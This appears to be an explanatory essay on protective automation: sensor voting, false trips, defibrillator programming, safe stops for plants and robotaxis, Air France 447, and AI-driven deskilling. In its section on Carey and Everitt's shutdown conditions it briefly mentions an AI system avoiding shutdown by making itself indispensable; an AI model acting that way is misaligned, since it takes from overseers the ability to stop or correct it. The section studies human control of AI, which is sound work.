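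This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, which put the design within certification limits for a failure this severe. Airbus still rewrote the filter. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse outcome. Each false command was brief, and the pilots then regained normal control, whereas on the 737 MAX the effects of false commands accumulated.

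### The Superjet crash of July 2024

Comparing sensors does not help when they are all wrong in the same way. On 12 July 2024 a Sukhoi Superjet 100 crashed on a short flight from a maintenance plant at Lukhovitsy to Moscow, killing its three crew. Russian investigators finished their investigation a year later, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024). They concluded that maintenance staff had mixed up the covers of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors, according to the English version of their conclusion in BAAA's *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Superjet's erroneous angle-of-attack readings traced to swapped overlay plates* also traces the crash to this swap.

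As a result, the sensors of both main air data systems read too high. The aircraft first nosed down on its own as the flaps finished retracting. The crew disconnected the autopilot and regained some height, but they were unsure which instruments to believe and let the speed rise above the limit. The excessive speed triggered a second protective response, which raised panels on the wings that reduce lift. The investigators attributed the final dive to both protections working at once. The crew pulled the control stick all the way back, but this did not stop the dive. The last recorded speed was 365 knots.

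The protection against a high angle of attack acted on a false signal, but the excessive speed was real. The crew therefore contributed to the accident, although their manual had no procedure for this failure. The designer added one during the investigation.

### Choosing how many sensors must agree

Designers can trade false trips against missed trips by changing how many sensors must agree before the system acts. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe occasions, misses 1 per cent of real dangers, and errs independently of the others.

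| Rule for tripping | False trips | Missed trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two sensors can trip the system, it misses a danger only when both miss it, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01 per cent. But either one can cause a false trip, so these almost double. Requiring both to agree reverses the figures. With three sensors, the system errs when exactly two are wrong or when all three are:

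3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

This applies to both false and missed trips, so three sensors produce fewer of each than one does. With only two sensors, the designer has to decide which error is worse. A fire alarm in an empty warehouse might reasonably respond to either of two detectors, because a needless alarm does little harm. The redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, because pushing the nose down by mistake can be far more dangerous than failing to push it down when needed.

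The same aircraft can use different rules for mild and strong actions. On the Avro RJ100, a regional jet, one sensor is enough to shake the control column as a warning. The stick pusher, which moves the column forward, activates only if one sensor shows a high angle and the other shows either a high angle or a rapid change. Aerossurance's *Swedish Stick Shake* (2017) describes a false activation after take-off from Malmö in September 2016. The left sensor, which was wrong by at least 45 degrees, set off the shaker at lift-off. When the aircraft entered cloud 660 feet above the ground, the pusher activated too. Swedish investigators thought that turbulence had most likely made the healthy sensor's reading change quickly enough to meet the second condition, so a fault in one sensor was enough to trigger the pusher in rough air. The crew switched the system off and landed normally.

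Shared faults, like the one in Ariane 5's two inertial units, make the figures in the table too optimistic. Suppose that one error in ten has a cause that affects every sensor at once, such as ice, a mistake in maintenance or a flaw in common software. Each sensor still errs 1 per cent of the time, but 0.1 percentage points of that now come from the shared cause. The two-of-three rule gives

0.1% + about 0.02% = about 0.12%,

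which is four times the earlier figure. Nor can more sensors of the same kind bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. The swapped covers on the Superjet were a fault of this kind. Different types of sensor help more, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. A computer could, for example, check a high angle of attack against the aircraft's speed, weight and attitude.

### When a protective response is worth having

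Even a low rate of false trips can be too high if real danger is rare. Let *p* be the chance of real danger on any one occasion, *d* the share of dangers that the response detects, and *f* the share of safe occasions on which it trips anyway. *H* is the harm that a correct trip averts, and *S* is the harm that any trip does. A correct trip then gains *H − S* and a false one costs *S*. On average, the response does more good than harm if

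*p* · *d* · (*H* − *S*) > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *S*.

Suppose danger arises on 1 flight in 100,000, the response detects 99 per cent of dangers, and it trips falsely on 1 safe flight in 1,000. In a million flights, the response will act correctly on 9.9 of the 10 dangerous ones and trip falsely on about 1,000 safe ones. That is about 101 false trips for each true one, so *H − S* must be more than about 101 times *S*, which means *H* must be more than about 102 times *S*.

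Many devices pass this test easily. If a needless shutdown loses an hour's production and a correct one prevents an explosion, *H* may be thousands of times *S*. But if a trip can destroy the aircraft, *S* is about as large as any harm the trip could prevent, and no realistic *H* is a hundred times larger. The original MCAS was even worse, because a correct activation kept the control column from feeling too light, while false activations led to the deaths of 346 people. Not every false activation would end in a crash, as the flight from Denpasar showed, but *H* was so small that even a modest chance of a crash outweighed it.

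The formula also shows how much a second sensor can help. If both must agree and their errors are independent, *f* falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, while *d* falls only from 99 to 98 per cent. *H* then need only be 1.1 times *S*. But if one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, *f* falls only to about 1 in 10,000, and *H* must be about 11 times *S*. Limiting the action reduces *S* directly, which helps even when every sensor is wrong. The same arithmetic applies to an AI safety classifier that screens millions of harmless requests to find a few dangerous ones.

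In practice, *p* and *H* are hard to estimate because engineers can count false trips but not the accidents that a device has prevented. The formula also gives *S* the same value in true and false trips, and assumes that the danger would always have done its full harm without the response, although some dangers pass on their own. A design can also pass the test and still be worse than one that acts more gently or waits a little longer.

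### MADIT-RIT: a trial of slower defibrillators

Cardiologists have randomly assigned patients to more or less sensitive settings on implanted defibrillators, an experiment that aviation authorities can't run with passengers and aircraft. These devices monitor the heart and treat dangerously fast rhythms with either a shock or a burst of rapid, weaker pulses called antitachycardia pacing. They can misclassify a fast but harmless rhythm as dangerous and treat the patient unnecessarily.

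The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, randomly assigned each of 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device. All the patients were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had never had one. The researchers followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Programming | When the device treated a fast rhythm | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 beats a minute, after 2.5 seconds | 20% | 6.6% |
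| High-rate | Only from 200 beats a minute | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute, sooner at higher rates | 5% | 4.3% |

Making the devices less ready to act therefore prevented at least three-quarters of inappropriate therapy. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) also compares the delayed and conventional groups for signs that the delayed devices missed real dangers. The share of patients who fainted, a likely sign of an untreated dangerous rhythm, was 4.5 per cent in both. Appropriate shocks were also about equally common, at 3 and 4 per cent. However, 18 per cent of patients in the conventional group received appropriate pacing, compared with 2 per cent in the delayed group. Many of the rhythms that the conventional devices correctly identified would probably have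 stopped by themselves within the minute, so treating them averted little harm.

The fall in deaths is less certain than the fall in inappropriate therapy. Only about 70 patients died across the three groups. In the delayed group, the estimated death rate was 44 per cent lower than with conventional programming, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 70 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher. The evidence was stronger for the high-rate group, where the death rate was roughly half that with conventional programming.

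Researchers disagree about why fewer patients died. One explanation is that the therapy itself damages the heart. A consensus statement by the European Heart Rhythm Association, the Heart Rhythm Society, the Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society and their Latin American counterpart links a single shock to a two- to five-fold increase in mortality, most often from worsening heart failure. But failing hearts also produce more abnormal rhythms, so the link may partly reflect that sicker patients receive more shocks. This weakens the observational evidence that shocks kill, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between the trial's groups, because patients were assigned to them at random.

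Studies of individual patients don't settle the question either. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy* found no significant link overall between inappropriate therapy and death, but it had too few patients to detect a modest effect. Among patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, an enlarged and weakened heart, inappropriate pacing was associated with higher mortality, but inappropriate shocks were not. The pacing result rests on only 22 patients, but it is relevant because most of the inappropriate therapy that the less sensitive settings prevented in MADIT-RIT was pacing. MADIT-RIT gives good evidence that those settings were better for its patients, but much weaker evidence about how they saved lives.

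Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, argued in an editorial quoted by Stuart in *AHA* that, as a general rule, doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry that took this approach further, with more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2 per cent had symptoms from slower rhythms that the device left untreated, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

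How long a device can safely wait depends on the danger. At 170 to 199 beats a minute, many patients' hearts still pump enough blood to keep them conscious, which leaves time to see whether the rhythm settles. A patient may collapse within seconds at much higher rates, where even the delayed programming in MADIT-RIT acted sooner.

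## Stopping when there is no safe place to stop: chemical plants and driverless cars

Better sensors and longer waits reduce false trips, but they don't help if the stop itself is dangerous. Whether a stopped machine is safe depends on what its power was doing before the stop and on what can happen while it stands still. Engineers often treat a stopped machine as safe because a blade at rest cannot cut anyone and a parked car cannot run anyone over.

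### Escalators, machine tools and chemical plants

An escalator's emergency stop can throw riders forward. A glide stop is gentler, but the escalator may travel up to 60 inches before it halts, and a scarf caught in it could be pulled in further. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

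The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on afterwards, for instance so that a motor can hold a load in position. Cutting the power at once is simple and reliable because nothing else has to work. But a heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes after losing power, while a motor that still has current can slow it in seconds.

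In a chemical plant, a dangerous reaction can continue after the machinery stops. Suppose a reactor holds five tonnes of a typical organic liquid. The reaction releases 200 kilowatts of heat, and a cooling system removes it equally fast. If a shutdown stops the cooling pump, the chemicals keep reacting and the liquid warms by about 1.2°C a minute at first. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, so after about six minutes the vessel would be producing heat twice as fast. If nothing slows the reaction or restores cooling, the pressure can rise until the vessel vents or bursts.

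Operators therefore have to shut down such a plant in a set order, which Perez calls a "sequenced shutdown". For this reactor, they might first cut off the supply of fresh chemicals, then keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then lower the pressure and switch off the pumps. Engineers work out the order in advance and back it with several layers of protection: alarms to prompt the operators, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment.

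This is compatible with the fail-safe practice of designing a plant to move towards shutdown when it loses power. When the power fails, a spring can close the chemical supply valve while another opens the cooling water valve. The safe state is then a particular arrangement of open and closed valves, which engineers have to choose for each process.

A safe state also has to last. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and opened its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Air then slowly leaked out of the brakes, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train rolled away. The derailment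 and fire killed 47 people. The shutdown was manual, but it had the same shared dependence as the F-22's oxygen supply, because stopping the engine removed the fire hazard but also cut off the brakes' air supply.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car with a serious fault has nobody at the wheel to take over, so its software must end the trip. The software is designed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, a set of definitions for driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard.

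Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. Its scheme appears in a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

| Degraded state | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive normally, with a harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Drive under stricter limits | Complete the trip and return for repair |
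| 3 | Drive with reduced performance | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Use only its secondary driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Stop, after losing its primary driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

This is a sensible way to match the stop to the fault, but the cars with the worst faults have the least choice about where they stop. In state 5, the car stops in its lane whether that lane is on a quiet street or in a tunnel. The scheme also assumes that a car that can move can tell whether moving is safe.

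### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no one inside was driving through a junction in central San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. A pedestrian had entered the crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her back into the Cruise car's path.

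Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the sequence from the car's cameras and other recorded data. The times below are in seconds from the Cruise car's first contact with her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time. |
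| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over. |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's movement, and the traction control system activates. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation puts the car into a degraded state, which orders a stop. |
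| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact had occurred. After a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay put. The software treated a side collision as less severe, so the car would move to the outermost lane and stop there. The software located the impact from its record of where nearby objects had been just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it.

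After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, even if it could not identify the object, so the loss of her classification as a pedestrian did not cause the pull-over. The software got her position wrong, and then the car's. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the car as not yet having reached an acceptable stopping place.

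One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

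Koopman and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid it and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman replies that the car had time to stop, since by Exponent's own calculation, braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in the lane would have prevented contact. But they agree about the pull-over. Cruise's filing includes Exponent's conclusion that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. This conclusion carries extra weight because Exponent was working for Cruise.

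The pull-over was a protective response, and the accident belongs in this class because the car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed where it first stopped. She would still have had severe injuries from being struck twice and run over by a wheel. It is harder to say how much the dragging added to them. Koopman thinks the increase was severe, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

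A different protective response limited the harm. The wheel mismatch made the software treat the car as faulty and stop it, although the software still had not recognised that someone was trapped. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Even after the final stop, the pedestrian was not safe, because a tyre was resting on at least one of her legs. Emergency crews asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

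### What the recall changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the fault could arise when a car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, and that with the updated software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained the recall by saying that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

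Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident, so road experience alone might not have revealed the problem for years. The estimate counts only the harm from pulling over wrongly, not the collisions that cars avoided by moving out of traffic, so it cannot show whether the old rule did more harm than good.

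Complaints about Cruise cars stranded in San Francisco's streets began almost as soon as the service started in summer 2022, and people also accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly after a collision. That is conjecture, but designers do face this trade-off. A car that stays still after every bump will sometimes block an ambulance, and one that always clears the road will sometimes move when somebody is underneath it. Waiting briefly for a remote operator would reduce the danger to a person under the car and add only a modest delay, if an operator is free.

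Waymo, another robotaxi company, ran short of free operators on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Asking for help at a confusing junction is reasonable for one car but works badly when hundreds do it at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

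### When obeying a stop command is enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what must be true for a person's power to shut down an AI system to guarantee a good result. They measure outcomes by their value to the person, with zero as a neutral level, and call a system beneficial if the expected value of using it is at least zero. Three conditions together guarantee this:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when the person tells it to.
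- **Vigilance:** the person gives the command whenever, on the information available, shutting down has a higher expected value than letting the system proceed.
- **Caution:** the expected value of shutting the system down is at least zero.

The proof is short. Write *U* for the value of what actually happens and *U*ₛ for the value if the system shuts down. Whenever stopping would be better than proceeding, a vigilant person orders a stop and an obedient system carries it out, so the outcome is the same as stopping. In all other cases the outcome is at least as good as stopping. Averaged over every case, this gives

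E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*ₛ].

Obedience and vigilance therefore guarantee only that the result is no worse than a shutdown, which is a poor guarantee if a shutdown is disastrous. Caution adds the condition that E[*U*ₛ] ≥ 0, so E[*U*] is also at least zero.

Carey and Everitt introduced caution to deal with a system that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable, but a machine can fail this condition without trying to avoid shutdown. The conditions also apply to automatic protection if a trigger takes the person's place. Vigilance then means that the trigger never misses a necessary trip, obedience means that the protective action works, and caution means that the stopped state is acceptable. Vigilance permits needless stops, so a system with many false trips can meet all three conditions if stopping it does no harm on average.

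The best available stop is not always a safe one. Suppose a car loses most of its sensors halfway through a tunnel. Driving on almost blind has an expected value of −50. Stopping in the lane has an expected value of −5, because another vehicle may hit the car or the queue behind it may trap an ambulance. A vigilant supervisor orders a stop, and the car should obey. Obeying avoids a much worse outcome, but the expected value is still below zero because no stopped state available in the tunnel meets the caution condition.

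Railways often delay the stop when a train is in a tunnel. On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get out. This works only if the passengers know that someone has heard them. Perez describes how smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013. Passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

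For a driverless car on a railway crossing, stopping can be worse than carrying on. A remote supervisor might receive a fault warning but be unable to see where the car is. On most roads, a car with that fault should stop at once, so a vigilant supervisor would order a stop. If the car is on the tracks and a train is coming, it will stop in the train's path, even though the car has obeyed and the supervisor has met the vigilance condition, which depends only on the information available.

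The caution condition may not rule this out either. Carey and Everitt describe a cautious system as one that people can always shut down without harm, but their formula takes an average across situations. Suppose an ordinary stop has a value of +1, a stop in front of a train has a value of −500, and one stop in 1,000 happens on a crossing. The average is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 ≈ +0.5.

The car meets the requirement, even though obeying the command to stop on the crossing could kill its passengers. Car designers would need a stricter requirement that stopping be acceptable wherever the car might stop.

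A car can partly meet that requirement before any fault appears by waiting short of a crossing until there is room on the far side, as careful human drivers do. Designers can also define the stop command as "clear the tracks, then stop", which resembles a category 1 stop because the car keeps its power until it reaches a better position. But this requires backup steering, propulsion and sensing that survive the original fault. The car must also confirm that nobody is in front of it or underneath it, which Cruise's car did not do.

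AI systems that do not drive anything can also lack a safe place to stop, as when a software agent is halted between two steps of a task. Carey and Everitt warn that directly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they write, a shutdown ends the system's influence on the world and responsibly returns control to the user. The caution condition is difficult to check because doing so requires knowing how much people would value the stopped state. They suggest training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects, which could keep it safe to stop in more situations without a full account of what people value.

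## Automation that withdraws and leaves people in charge: Air France 447 and medical AI

Automation sometimes protects a system by switching itself off, as an autopilot does when its sensors give conflicting readings. Whether the people who take over can cope depends partly on how much they still practice the task the automation usually does.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, bound for Paris from Rio de Janeiro with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

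An A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Heaters keep them clear, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The airspeed reading from that probe is then too low, usually for a minute or two.

The flight control computers can reject one bad speed reading if the other two agree. If those two also differ too much, or if the speed in use seems to drop by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to a reduced set of rules called alternate law. Under the normal rules, the aircraft can't stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning. The autopilot also disconnects when it has too few valid sources of air data. On flight 447, the crew lost the autopilot and the stall protection at almost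 the same time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft rolls to the right. One co-pilot takes the controls and moves his stick left and back. |
| 02:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet. |
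| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again. The aircraft levels off near 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
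| About 02:12:17 | The co-pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The airspeed fault lasted about a minute, but the stall lasted more than three. The BEA attributed the first pull on the stick to surprise, a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude, and unfamiliar control rules. It could not establish why the co-pilot kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or afraid of flying too fast, since the cockpit display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Guidance bars on his main display had also reappeared by themselves and were indicating a climb.

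### Whether the autopilot should have disconnected

There was a good reason to stop using the airspeed readings. The autopilot had no way to determine which of them was right, and Qantas 72, another A330, had pitched down eight months earlier because its computers accepted false data. An autopilot that acted on the low readings might have dived to regain speed the aircraft had never lost.

A computer could also have avoided this by holding the aircraft's attitude with a suitable thrust until the speeds agreed again, instead of disconnecting. The aircraft had been flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, in light to moderate turbulence, and its engines and attitude sensors were working. The thrust control already did something similar when it disconnected, by freezing the engines at their last setting. That setting was too low because the system had just reduced thrust to slow the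 aircraft slightly. The engines were turning at 84 per cent of their reference speed, when level flight needed 95 per cent. A temporary hold would therefore have needed a preset thrust for the aircraft's weight and height.

The computers could also have shown the crew what was wrong. The switch to alternate law came from a monitor designed to react to events such as the icing of several probes, but the crew saw no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. They instead saw a series of messages about systems that had stopped working, which, according to the BEA, probably made them think they had several failures instead of one.

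Nobody knows whether flight 447 would have survived if the autopilot had kept flying on false speeds. The case against removing the stall protection is stronger than the case against disconnecting the autopilot, because with the protection in place the co-pilot could not have stalled the aircraft by pulling back. This assumes the protection could have worked properly without reliable airspeed, which engineers would have had to establish. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and survived, so a handover to the pilots could succeed.

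Better probes would have made the handover less likely. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France knew the probes were deficient and had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed how serious probe icing was, but decided not to make the change mandatory.

### A stall warning that the crew did not act on

The stall warning uses vanes that need a good flow of air to measure the angle of attack. To prevent false alarms, its designers made it stop when all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. The rule meant to prevent false alarms had silenced a real one and made the correct action seem to cause the danger. The BEA thought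 the stopping and starting added to the captain's confusion.

Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall during the 54 seconds of continuous warning. They may not have taken it in, because an altitude alert had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. Or they may have heard it and not believed it. In earlier incidents, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA suggested that those crews did not know what triggered the warning or how close they were to the threshold. On flight 447, the first brief warnings may also have made the later one less credible, although one co-pilot's pull on the stick had helped to trigger them.

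Frequent false alarms give people a better reason for distrust. In the earlier example of a device with about 101 false trips for every true one, someone who ignored every alarm would be right about 99 per cent of the time. Operators need fewer false alarms, or a quick way to check whether an alarm is true. Telling them to take alarms more seriously does little to change those odds.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

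The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are often badly placed to take over from a machine. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft, and her argument has several steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is a miscellaneous set of tasks, such as watching the machine and dealing with its failures.
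2. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching may overcorrect like a beginner.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results.
4. Someone who has not been in control lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. In an emergency there may be no time for that.
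5. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation.

Watching the machine closely doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, the person also can't check them in real time.

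Suppose an operator deals with 1,000 situations a year, 10 of them hard. If a machine takes over the 990 easy ones, the operator gets one-hundredth of the practice, and every remaining case is hard. If a better machine then handles half of those, the operator faces only five a year, probably the strangest.

The better machine does not necessarily make accidents more common. If it halves the number of takeovers, total failures rise only if people fail at each one more than twice as often. Bainbridge argues that designers should count the loss of practice as a drawback and pay for training to offset it. The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people the fewest chances to learn on the job.

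She also recommended different responses depending on the machine and the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. When a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When there is slightly more time, people can gain a few minutes by taking actions they have practised until they can do them automatically. For flight 447, setting a known attitude and thrust would have been such an action.

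Operators may resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though their procedures and automation rely on people to adapt.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods describe automation that keeps control when it should give it up. They call it strong if it has the authority to act on its own, and silent if people cannot easily tell what it is doing or will do next. Such automation may also be hard to redirect. The crew of Ethiopian 302 switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. When they turned the motor back on, MCAS could act again. Flight 447's autopilot had the opposite fault of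 giving up control, but it was just as silent about the reason. Woods (2025) extends the argument to AI agents, whose mistakes will have larger consequences as people give them more authority.

### What happens when AI help is removed

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI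 in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

*Brainrot* (2026) concludes from this that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. But random assignment only determined which days had AI after the tool arrived. The six-point fall comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to treat more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per patient, which matter more, did not fall. *Faster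 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects similar objections and calls the finding a "contested first signal".

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the tool in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, the tool should have made up for much of the loss. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without the tool.

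A longer study found no decline in adenoma detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI held steady among weaker doctors and improved among stronger ones. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the study covered one centre, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system among its authors.

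A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), found, however, that in the Japanese data doctors working without AI detected more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths. If so, the detection rate, which both studies relied on, is a poor measure of skill. Neither study shows clearly whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

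Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI give firmer results but cover much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between the people in them.

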